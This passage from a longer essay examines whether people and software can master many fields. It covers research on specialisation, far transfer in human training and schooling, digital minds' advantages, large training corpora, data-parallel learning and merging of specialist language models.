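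The age data are the least reliable, because the inventors whom Jones could match were not a random sample. Changes in field measure specialisation only indirectly. Jones used solo inventors for this measure because a specialist in a team can move into a new field by relying on a colleague. Cheaper travel and telephone calls could also explain the growth of teams, since they would make collaboration easier even if knowledge had not become any deeper.

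Comparing fields in the same period helps separate these explanations. Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents that drew on deeper knowledge had larger teams, and their solo inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Inventors in both fields had the same telephones, so cheaper communication cannot easily explain the difference.

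The age at first invention, however, hardly varied with depth. In 31 of the 36 categories the average was about 29. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If drug research required many more years of education than toy design and paid no better over a lifetime, people would avoid it until the rewards evened out. Inventors in deep fields therefore study about as long as others and cover less ground. They could study for longer, since most have decades of work ahead of them at 29, so lack of time alone does not explain their narrowness. They also judge that more breadth is not worth the years it takes.

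People studied longer over the twentieth century. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) looked at research that won Nobel Prizes and at major inventions listed in histories of technology. The average age at which people made these advances rose by about six years, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

Jones estimates that about 40% of the eight years reflects an older population, which contains more older researchers. Most of the rest comes from later starts. Great innovators typically began active research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000, and he found no sign that they became more productive later in life to compensate. The two world wars provide evidence that training caused the later starts, because people whose studies a war had interrupted had to make up the lost training afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *Age and Great Invention*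 (Jones, 2005), also found no upward trend in the ages of baseball's most valuable players or of people who broke world records in track and field. Unlike the content of physics, the rules of baseball have not become harder to learn. But athletes are an imperfect comparison, because they peak so young that an ageing population would barely affect their figures.

An eight-year delay is a real loss in a human career. The delay would matter less if people lived longer, and being able to copy experience would remove most of it. Jones's results are some of the best evidence that human limits cause specialisation, but they suggest that slow communication between generations matters at least as much as short lives.

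### When breadth helps

Some people have mastered several fields despite these difficulties. The historian Peter Burke's *The Polymath* (2020) lists 500 of them in the West since the fifteenth century. Herbert Simon, who helped produce the early estimate of how long chess masters practise, won both the Nobel prize in economics and the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Much of his work in both fields concerned how people solve problems and make decisions, so he could use some of what he knew from one in the other.

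Lists of this kind show that the human brain can hold several fields at a high level. They are a poor guide to how hard that is, because they leave out people who tried to master several fields and failed at all of them. Burke describes a "Leonardo syndrome", named after Leonardo da Vinci, in which polymaths scatter their efforts and leave projects unfinished. The earlier polymaths also had less to learn. In Jones's terms, *D* was small, so the same education could cover more fields.

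Broader experience may also help people who end up excelling in only one field. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 international top performers in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They compared the very best people in a field with those just below them, such as Nobel laureates with winners of national science prizes.

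The very best had typically done more outside their main discipline. On average, world-class athletes had practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes. Nobel laureates had more experience of other sciences, other professions, and pursuits such as music and crafts. In a sample of 911 operas by 59 famous composers, operas tended to be more successful if the composer had written more works across all genres, but less successful if he had written more operas of the same type.

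The gap in experience outside the main discipline was 0.51 standard deviations in athletics, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. A standard deviation measures how much people typically vary, and half of one is a moderate gap. If experience follows a bell curve, a gap of that size would put about 69% of the better group above the other group's average.

Güllich and colleagues also found that the very best had often been slower starters. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. That comparison involves only 24 players, but the larger datasets on athletes and scientists show a similar pattern.

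Critics suspect that selection explains some of this. Michel Nivard objects that looking only at elite performers can make a relationship that is positive in the whole population look negative (Punditokraterne, *Selektions bias*, 2025, a Danish blog post). Suppose a squad admits athletes whose combined junior results and current form are good enough. Those with poor junior results get in only if their current form is excellent, while former junior stars can get in with weaker form. Within the squad, worse junior results will then go with better current form, even if early success generally helps. The same could happen with specialised practice.

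*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, presents simulations in which selection alone produces such patterns. It also reports that the patterns in real chess and athletics data depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Güllich and colleagues anticipated two related objections: that performance varies too little among the best to reveal its causes, and that extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second measurement. They reply that neither explains a relationship that changes direction. This does not answer Nivard, because selection can also change a relationship's direction, though it doesn't always. If people entered a dataset purely because of their adult performance, and early success went with better adult performance at every level, the best adults would still have better early records. The strength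 of Nivard's objection therefore depends on how people got into each dataset, and the benefits of breadth are uncertain until someone checks.

Even if the benefits are real, they apply at a higher level of skill than the argument about software requires. Güllich and colleagues report that among adults just below the elite, whose level is closer to that of established professionals, practice in other disciplines makes a negligible difference, while practice in one's own still helps. The Nobel laureates also did not necessarily master their other pursuits, since a chemist can learn to play the cello well enough to enjoy it in far fewer than 10,000 hours.

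Güllich and colleagues suggest that early breadth might help because young people who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them and less likely to be injured or burn out. On either explanation, knowing the other disciplines would be of no further use once the person had settled on one. The group also suggests that varied experience makes people better at learning. If so, a model that assumes 10,000 hours for every field overstates the time needed to master several.

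## Does skill in one field carry over to another in people?

A second field would take fewer hours to learn than the first if some skill carried over between them. Psychologists call this carryover transfer. Near transfer is a gain in a closely related task, and far transfer is a gain in a loosely related one. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of algebra, which might help a student with geometry (near transfer) or Chinese (far transfer).

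Many nineteenth-century teachers defended Latin by arguing that it trained the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of claim in 1901. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and then judged figures of other sizes and shapes. Only part of their improvement carried over to the new figures. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

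If transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) expect analytic geometry to help with calculus, because the two overlap, but see no reason why Latin sentence structure should. The theory is imprecise because there is no agreed way to count elements. Sala and colleagues include shared concepts as well as shared appearances, so two problems that look nothing alike may still have an element in common. A defender of the theory can explain almost any failure of transfer afterwards by saying that the tasks shared too little.

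### What chess masters remember

Chess provides more direct evidence of what experts learn. In 1973 Chase and Simon showed chess positions for five seconds each to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When a position came from a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others.

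If masters had better memories in general, they should have remembered the random positions better too. Chase and Simon inferred that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remember each one as a single item. A castled king behind its pawns is one example. According to Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), expert players know tens of thousands of chunks. Knowing them does not help a player diagnose a patient or draft a contract.

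Three players are a very small sample, and later experiments found that strong players do remember random positions slightly better than weak ones, although their advantage is much smaller than with real positions. Gobet and Simon explained in 1996 that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. The small advantage could also come partly from better general memory, since chess players tend to score well on memory tests. The large advantage on real positions still needs an explanation specific to chess.

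Experts can be narrow even within their own field. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) describes an experiment in which chess masters performed about one standard deviation worse at recalling positions or finding the best move when the positions came from openings they did not play. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports a similar pattern in medicine, where skill transfers only partially between cardiology and neurology. A profession may therefore consist of several smaller skills that a person has to learn separately.

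### Training in chess, music and memory

Training in chess, music or memory could still strengthen a general ability that many tasks need, such as working memory. Experts would then do better at all those tasks, even in fields that share no content with their own.

Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on children and young adolescents to see whether skill in one field carries over to another. The figures below show, in standard deviations, how much more the trained children improved than the control group did on tests of general ability and school subjects. On the usual IQ scale, 0.34 standard deviations would be about five points.

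| Training | All studies | Control group carried on as usual | Control group did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last two columns differ because a new activity can raise test scores for reasons unrelated to its content. Children who join a chess class may try harder because the class is exciting or because their teachers expect them to improve. A control group that learns checkers gets the same excitement, so any remaining difference in scores should come from chess itself. For music and working memory, very little difference remained.

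Near transfer depended much less on the choice of control group. Children who practised working-memory tasks improved on other memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations more than children who carried on as usual, and by 0.44 more than children who did something else.

Comparing chess only with checkers could hide a benefit that both games share. An experiment by Sala and Gobet could have revealed such a benefit because it also included children who were taught neither game. Among 233 Italian schoolchildren, some classes had 25 hours of chess lessons, others had 25 hours of checkers, and the rest had neither. On a six-question test of mathematical problem-solving afterwards, the chess players averaged 1.64, the checkers players 1.75 and the others 1.83, after adjustment for age and earlier scores. These differences are well within chance. The test was short and the researchers did not assign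 classes at random, but there is no sign that either game helped.

In a much larger British trial, about 1,965 pupils in randomly chosen classes took a year of chess lessons and 1,900 pupils in other classes did not. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in national examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The second group had no alternative activity, so any lasting gain from the excitement of learning chess would also have shown up in the results, and none did.

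For music, Sala and Gobet later extended their analysis to 54 studies with 6,984 children. The effect was 0.23 against children who carried on as usual and 0.06 against children who did another activity. They report that Cooper, who pooled 21 studies of music and cognitive ability in 2019, found an effect of 0.21 even against groups that did another activity. Cooper left out school attainment as too different from cognitive ability, but the two kinds of test gave similar results in the larger analysis, so this choice probably does not explain the difference. The larger analysis is stronger evidence, though a small benefit for some outcomes is still possible.

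A more serious limitation is that these courses are short. Half of the music programmes lasted 30 hours or less, while mastery takes thousands, so they cannot show how decades of practice affect the mind. Longer programmes, of up to 507 hours, did not produce significantly larger effects, but even those are far from mastery. A study of twins offers some evidence about music training outside the laboratory. It found that twins who had trained in music had no higher IQs than their untrained co-twins.

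### Replies from defenders of cognitive training

Sala and colleagues pooled whole meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis. Their data covered 21,968 people of all ages and also included video games and games that involve physical exercise. Gobet and Sala put the far-transfer effect at 0.12 standard deviations across all studies. It falls to zero in studies with active control groups, after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was then within 0.03 of zero for all ten combinations of training and age group.

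The result is exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero when a statistical test showed no clear effect. But the uncorrected figures for music and working memory were already between 0.03 and 0.06 with active controls, so a different rule would probably have given an effect too small to be useful.

Gobet and Sala discuss a 2019 article in which Green and 47 colleagues defend cognitive training. Green and his colleagues argue that each kind of training will have its own pattern of effects, so an average over all of them could hide a programme that works. They also say that studies differ too much in method for easy comparison, and they call for more funding. Gobet and Sala reply that real differences between programmes would make results vary more than chance predicts, and that they found almost no such variation for far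 transfer. This is a good reply to the claim that many existing programmes work, but it doesn't rule out that an untried programme could work.

Au and colleagues, who questioned the role of active control groups, found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls, which would mean that placebo effects are not inflating the results. Gobet and Sala object that the analysis counted some studies more than once, included nothing published after 2016, and mixed near with far transfer. The last objection is especially important because near transfer barely depends on the type of control group, so including it would hide a difference that exists only for far transfer.

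Another defence is that training might help only some people. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and they see no reason why memory exercises should damage anyone's mind. Their answer works only if the average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be 0.03, which most of these analyses could not distinguish from zero.

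Researchers outside the dispute also find mixed results. *Training Willpower*, a review of ways to train self-control, lists 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, of which ten found near transfer and only four found far transfer. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024) pooled six meta-analyses in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*. They found that programmes ranging from memory tasks to exercise improved working memory by 0.335 standard deviations, but warn that the benefit in everyday life may be minimal.

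Most of the original experiments are too small to settle much on their own. Sala and colleagues report that a typical group had about 20 people, so a study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if its true size were 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people in each group.

### What school does

Schooling lasts much longer than any of these training programmes, and it does raise scores on intelligence tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets with over 600,000 participants and found gains of roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year of education.

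The estimates depend on how researchers separate the effect of school from the tendency of able children to stay there longer. One method compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a year apart in schooling, and gives a gain of 5.23 points. A second uses laws that made pupils stay at school longer, and gives 2.06 points. A third compares people who had similar test scores earlier in life but different amounts of education afterwards, and gives 1.20 points.

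Norway provided a good example of the second method when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, district by district, in a practically random order. The military later tested over 100,000 of the young men affected. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, report that each additional year of school had raised their IQ by about 3.7 points.

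The third method is less reliable. Suppose two eighteen-year-olds both score 110 and only one goes to university. Because test scores contain some luck, the one who goes is more likely to have scored below her true level. She will tend to do better on a later test even if university has taught her nothing relevant. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds a smaller benefit from higher education after allowing for this measurement error. This objection does not apply to the Norwegian reform, since the pupils did not choose the extra years.

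In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as well as acquired knowledge. This is some of the best evidence for broad carry-over in people. However, school is itself broad training. Children practise reading, arithmetic, remembering instructions and sitting tests, and these activities have a lot in common with intelligence tests, so a broad gain need not be far transfer.

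### Principles and analogies

Training in a general principle might transfer better than practice at a game. In the 1980s, Richard Nisbett and his colleagues tested this by teaching people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one, and then giving them everyday problems. One might be to explain why a second meal at a restaurant is often less good than an outstanding first one. Even brief training made people more likely to consider chance in their answers, including on topics the training examples had not covered.

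In a related study of postgraduate students, two years of psychology greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday matters. Medicine improved it somewhat, and law and chemistry hardly at all. Psychologists constantly use statistics to study people, which may be why their training carried over so well. These results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory if abstract principles such as the law of large numbers count as elements that problems can share, but they show that shared elements can connect fields that look very different.

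A person can know a principle and still fail to use it because they don't notice where it applies. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a patient with an inoperable tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weaker ray would leave the tumour intact. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten finds it unaided.

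Some students first read about a general who needs to capture a fortress but cannot send his whole army down any one road, because the roads are mined. He divides his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. Most of these students solved the tumour problem if the experimenters suggested that the story might help. Without the hint, most did not, although they had read the solution minutes earlier.

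Students therefore had the knowledge they needed and could use it, but did not think to recall it. Gick and Holyoak later found that people noticed the connection more often if they had first compared two stories based on the same principle. This suggests that teachers can make far transfer more likely by showing the same idea in several settings. A textbook chapter on the law of large numbers may also work partly as a hint, because students learn from it what kind of problem to look for.

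### Why abilities go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which may seem to contradict the weak results for far transfer. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had data on 1,091 people born in 1936 who took ten mental tests at about the age of 70. The correlations between tests were all positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.62. A single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores.

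Correlations between people and gains from training are different things, and a simple model shows how both findings can be true. Write a person's score on test *j* as

*xⱼ* = *λⱼg* + *sⱼ*,

where *g* is the person's level on the general factor, *λⱼ* is how strongly the test depends on it, and *sⱼ* is skill specific to that test. Suppose that all scores are in standard deviations, that specific skills are unrelated to *g* and to one another, and that two tests both have *λ* = 0.7. Their correlation is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If all we know about someone is that she scored one standard deviation above average on the first test, our best guess is that she scored about half a standard deviation above average on the second.

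Suppose she practises for the first test and her score rises by one standard deviation. Her score on the second test will not change if the practice raised only her specific skill, but it will rise too if the practice somehow raised *g*. The correlation between the tests is consistent with both outcomes, so only evidence about training can show which one occurs.

Ritchie and colleagues used this distinction to study schooling. Almost all the participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11, so the researchers could adjust for early ability. They compared three statistical models, in which education raised only the general factor, both the general factor and some specific skills, or only specific skills. The model with only specific skills fitted best. In that model, more education was associated with better scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on memory for stories, but had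 no detectable link with the other three, which tested holding numbers, letters or locations in mind.

The evidence for the third model is moderate. All three models fitted the data well, and the participants' schooling varied little from the average of 10.7 years. The researchers acknowledge that a general benefit may have existed earlier in life and faded by 70. That could reconcile their results with those of Judd and colleagues, who found better working memory in children aged 9 to 11.

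The general factor can explain why the same people often excel at several things. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. If chess lessons barely raise those scores, the most likely explanation is that able people more often take up chess and stay with it. Sala and colleagues likewise attribute mastery of several fields to faster learning rather than transfer.

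### Learning a second field

A person who wants a second field should therefore expect to save time only where it overlaps with the first. If she already knows a share *r* of what the new field requires, and it would take *T* hours from nothing, it will take her about

(1 − *r*) × *T*.

A person with 60,000 hours for training could master six fields if each took 10,000 hours and they had nothing in common. If she already knew 30% of each new field from the earlier ones, every field after the first would take 7,000 hours and she could master eight. The 30% is only an illustration, but even substantial overlap would not bring anyone close to mastering every field. Shared content should also reduce the work of keeping skills current, since a doctor who is both a cardiologist and a neurologist refreshes some of the same medical knowledge in either job.

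On this account, a broad first subject is more useful than a narrow one. Statistics helps a psychologist, an epidemiologist and an insurer, whereas knowing one chess opening helps little even with another. People therefore have little reason to take up chess or memory exercises as preparation for a profession. Sports teams have tried general perceptual and cognitive training, but Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, finds no consistent evidence that it improves performance on the field.

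A person who masters two fields will not necessarily combine them. A physician who is also a structural engineer may never notice that a method for finding cracks in bridges could help her find weak points in arteries. The tumour experiment suggests that people often miss such connections until someone points them out.

### From people to machines

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". Even if they are right about people, this does not show that a software mind has to be narrow. Far transfer makes learning faster, but a mind can be broad without it if it has enough time to learn each field separately. The human experiments found that chess lessons did not improve children's mathematics, but they did not find that the lessons harmed it. In a small second experiment by Sala and Gobet, games replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science lessons.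 The Go players did somewhat worse in mathematics than pupils who kept their normal lessons, but the missed lessons could explain that.

A whole-brain emulation would presumably show the same pattern of transfer as the person it reproduced. An emulated physician would need to study engineering for about as many subjective hours as the original physician, though a faster computer might fit those hours into less calendar time.

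Skill may carry over between fields more in trained networks than in people, or less. Whether two problems share an element depends on how the learner represents them, and a network might represent the fortress and tumour problems in nearly the same way, or fail to capture a similarity that is obvious to people. The human trials also mostly add tens of hours of training to years of general experience, while pretraining builds a network's abilities from nothing. That could produce more carry-over than people get, or more interference between fields, which the human trials were not designed to detect.

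## Which human limits does software escape, and which does it keep?

People run out of time after mastering a few fields. Two well-known lists describe how software might do better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave ten advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) groups such advantages into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning.

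Some of Bostrom and Sotala's predictions have come true. The table below labels each advantage "observed" if existing systems have it, "plausible" if they could probably have it without a major invention, and "speculative" if it depends on something nobody yet knows how to build.

| Bostrom's advantage | The human limit | The position in software | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors run at about two billion cycles a second | Observed |
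| Internal communication | Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less | Signals between processors can travel at the speed of light | Observed |
| Number of elements | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | Developers can add more chips | Observed |
| Storage capacity | Four or five items in working memory | A language model can take a whole book as input | Observed |
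| Reliability and lifespan | Fatigue within hours, decline within decades | A saved file of weights does not tire or age | Observed |
| Editability | Surgeons cannot rewire a brain to order | Researchers can change any weight, but seldom know which ones to change | Observed in simple cases |
| Duplicability | A new worker takes decades to raise and train | Copying a file takes minutes or hours | Observed |
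| Goal coordination | Members of a group have interests of their own | Identical copies could share one goal | Plausible |
| Memory sharing | People must use speech, writing and gesture | Copies pool what they learn during training | Observed in training |
| New modules | Brains have built-in circuits for vision but none for engineering | A designer could build a part for each profession | Speculative |

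Speed, storage, lifespan, ease of copying and memory sharing most directly affect how many fields a mind can learn, and existing systems have all five advantages to some degree. Goal coordination would help a team of copies work together, but it would not give any of them knowledge of a new field.

Software can grow larger than a brain, but today's models are probably still smaller. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. The comparison assumes that a synapse does about the same job as a weight, which nobody has established.

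Sotala points out that most of the advantages on his list depend on how easily people, or the mind itself, can understand and modify the program. Training changes weights all the time, but changing them deliberately is hard because a single weight rarely means anything to a human reader. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported some progress, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. They claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest language models, could tell from another network's weights that the network played the video game Pong. Astra also fixed a known fault in a small language model by adjusting its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Both networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who was not involved, thinks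 Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same. Repairing a known fault is also much simpler than writing a profession's skills into a network by hand.

Sotala argues that a part of the mind designed for one kind of problem will do far better than a general-purpose part, because it can exploit regularities in that problem. He discusses one suggestion, a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of a computer program as directly as people see that an object is blue. If he is right, the best broad mind might be a collection of narrow parts. Unlike a human brain, which comes with a fixed set of such parts, a program could in principle keep adding them.

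### How much a model reads

The clearest difference between people and software is in how much they can take in. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading them would take

27 × 10¹² ÷ 238 ≈ 1.13 × 10¹¹ minutes,

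or about 216,000 years without a break. If people read for four hours a day for sixty years, it would take about 21,600 of them to get through the corpus once.

This estimate is rough because the corpus covers 119 languages and dialects as well as computer code, and the ratio of tokens to words is different for each. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens as textbooks, questions with answers, and code from dozens of fields, and it is unclear how much new information these added. But even if nine-tenths of the corpus were worthless, the rest would take a person more than 20,000 years to read.

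Language models also need far more text than people do. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Qwen3's training corpus is 180,000 times as large, and the essay estimates that the largest corpora are close to a million times as large. Qwen3 did not learn 180,000 times as much as an eighteen-year-old, so it must have learned much less from each token.

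The essay considers several explanations. Evolution might have given people a head start, but the human genome is far too small to hold the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. People also learn from sight and sound, yet those who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent in general. A third possibility is that models are still too small, since larger ones learn more from the same text. The essay answers this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to many training runs in 2022. It gives the average penalty for a wrong prediction as

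*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and with computation divided in the best way between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. Removing it completely, as an infinitely large model would, reduces the data needed for the same penalty by a factor of eight or nine. The essay says about ten. That is far too little to close a gap of 180,000, although nobody can test the formula at infinite size.

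A model can learn inefficiently and still become broad where text is plentiful. According to the essay, a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. A developer can afford to train a model this way because the expense is spread over billions of later uses. In a field with little text, though, the same inefficiency could prevent mastery.

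### Learning through many copies

A single processor would also take far too long to get through 36 trillion tokens, so developers divide the reading among many copies of a model. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The method has four steps:

1. Many identical copies of a network run on separate hardware.
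2. Each copy reads different text.
3. Each copy calculates how every weight should change to predict its own text better.
4. The copies average these changes, and each applies the average to its own weights.

All the copies remain identical afterwards, and each has learned something from text it never read. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and one reads a chemistry textbook while the other reads a volume of contract law. The textbook would raise the weight by 0.04 and the law volume would raise it by 0.02. The average is 0.03, so both copies set the weight to 0.53.

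With *m* copies, whose calculated changes are *g*₁ to *gₘ*, the update is

θ ← θ + (*g*₁ + … + *gₘ*)/*m*.

In the basic form of training, each copy's change is proportional to the slope of the prediction penalty on its text. The average of the slopes equals the slope of the average penalty, so a thousand copies that read one page each together make the same change as one machine that reads all thousand pages before adjusting. The copies are a single learner spread over many machines. People have no equivalent, because two students who read different books end up with different brains.

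In a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for human behaviour, a person would need about 3,200 years to communicate that much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zheng and Meister count only variation that matters to the task, while Hinton counts everything the copies send, much of which may be redundant. The University of Bristol's abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* says that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people. The multiple depends on how one counts, but the advantage is certainly large.

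Hinton has also compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The South Korean OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that this comparison misleads people about the systems they use. Developers do most of the training before they release a model. A released chatbot that seems to learn from a conversation is usually working from a stored record of it while its weights stay the same. The article adds that copies on different hardware do not calculate exactly the same results, and that one copy may need to raise a weight that another needs to lower.

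The objection about released models is correct. If a thousand copies of a model work in a thousand law firms, none benefits from the others' experience until the developer collects the records and trains a new version, which privacy rules may prevent. The other objections are weaker. Rounding differences between machines are small, and copies produce conflicting weight changes at every step of ordinary training, which still works because the copies soon average again and other weights can adjust.

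### Merging copies that trained apart

Bostrom and Sotala imagined a bolder kind of sharing. In Bostrom's version, a billion copies synchronise once an hour. In Sotala's, a mind could master a skill and pass it to others as a self-contained module. The equivalent for breadth would be to train one copy on medicine and another on engineering for months, then merge them into a single network with both skills.

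Researchers have a simple way to attempt this. They subtract the original weights θ₀ from a specialist's weights θᵢ to get a list of changes, called a task vector:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀.

They then add a share of each specialist's changes to the original model:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₖτₖ.

A task vector is the closest thing so far to Sotala's skill module. Developers can also subtract a task vector from a model to make it lose a skill (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*).

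The method works only between closely related models. According to *ACLArena* (2026), averaging makes sense because all the specialists started from the same model, which keeps their weights in a shared region. Two networks that started differently may store the same skill in different places. If the unit that responds to chemical formulas is the twelfth in one network and the fortieth in the other, averaging the weights position by position will mix each of these units with something unrelated. Hitit and colleagues note that researchers must first match up the units. Bostrom anticipated this when he wrote that minds would need a standard format to exchange memories directly.

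Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, ran the largest test. They trained specialists in nine fields from the same starting model, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and evaluated 10,866 merged models. Merging came close to the performance of a model trained on all nine fields together, and took almost no computation once the specialists existed. The average prediction penalty for *k* merged specialists followed the formula

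*L* = *L*∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

in which both *L*∞ and *A* tend to be lower for larger models. Six of the nine specialists were typically enough for over 90% of the improvement. With all nine, the penalty was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about distant disciplines than they first appear. Five of the nine fields were branches of mathematics, and the others were programming, physics, chemistry and biology. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the worked solutions that the mathematics and science specialists imitated. The shares λ also add up to a fixed total, so each specialist in a merger of nine contributes only about a ninth of its changes. Wang and colleagues' theory is that adding specialists helps by averaging out the differences between them, so part of the gain may come from what the specialists learned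 in common, such as a way of setting out solutions, rather than from nine separate bodies of knowledge. However, the group found the same pattern when it added medicine, Japanese, Korean and other subjects on a model with 3 billion weights.

Smaller studies found larger losses. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged the weights of specialist versions of a small decision-making model, and the merged model kept about 52% of the specialists' gains. Training one model on all the data did better. *Selecting and Merging* (2025) compared the two approaches on recognising names of people, places and other things in text. Joint training beat merging in the fields the models had trained on, but merging generally did best in new ones. *Expert Merging* (2025) used a more elaborate method that learns how much each specialist should contribute at each layer of the network, and it sometimes outperformed training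 on the mixed data.

Results are worst when nobody has planned the merger. Hitit and colleagues tested six merging methods on 16 benchmarks, using four base models and twelve public versions of each that different developers had adapted for their own purposes. Only the simplest method, adding the task vectors together, reliably produced a model better than the original and every individual version, and the improvement was generally below 1%. This was a demanding standard, since a merged model could keep many of the individual versions' skills without beating each of them on average.

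An alternative is to keep the specialists separate inside one program. *KALAVAI* (2026) found that during training, specialists steadily improved in their own field and got worse in others. Giving them all equal weight produced worse results than using the best single specialist. A trained router, a small component that decides which specialists to use for each token, restored good performance in every field. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) likewise combines separately trained specialists into a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Keeping the specialists separate avoids losing what each one knows through averaging, but the program grows with every specialist added. Such a program would meet the argument's requirement that one mind hold many skills, if a program with separate compartments counts as one mind.

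Some companies already build products by merging specialist models. Cohere trained several specialists for *Command A* (2025), a model for business use, and merged their weights between rounds of joint training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that used reinforcement learning to train one specialist in following instructions, another in calling software functions and a third in general tasks. Long training in a single area damaged the models' general abilities, so none was suitable for use alone, and the developers merged all three.

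Specialist models can also teach a single model, which avoids averaging their weights. As *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) explains, DeepSeek had specialists produce worked examples and then trained DeepSeek-V3.2 to imitate them. For another model, MiMo Flash V2, several specialists gave feedback on the learner's own attempts. This can work between networks with quite different weights, just as human teaching can work between different brains. It is slower than copying a file, but models don't suffer fatigue as human teachers do, and they can produce millions of examples.

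### What still takes time and materials

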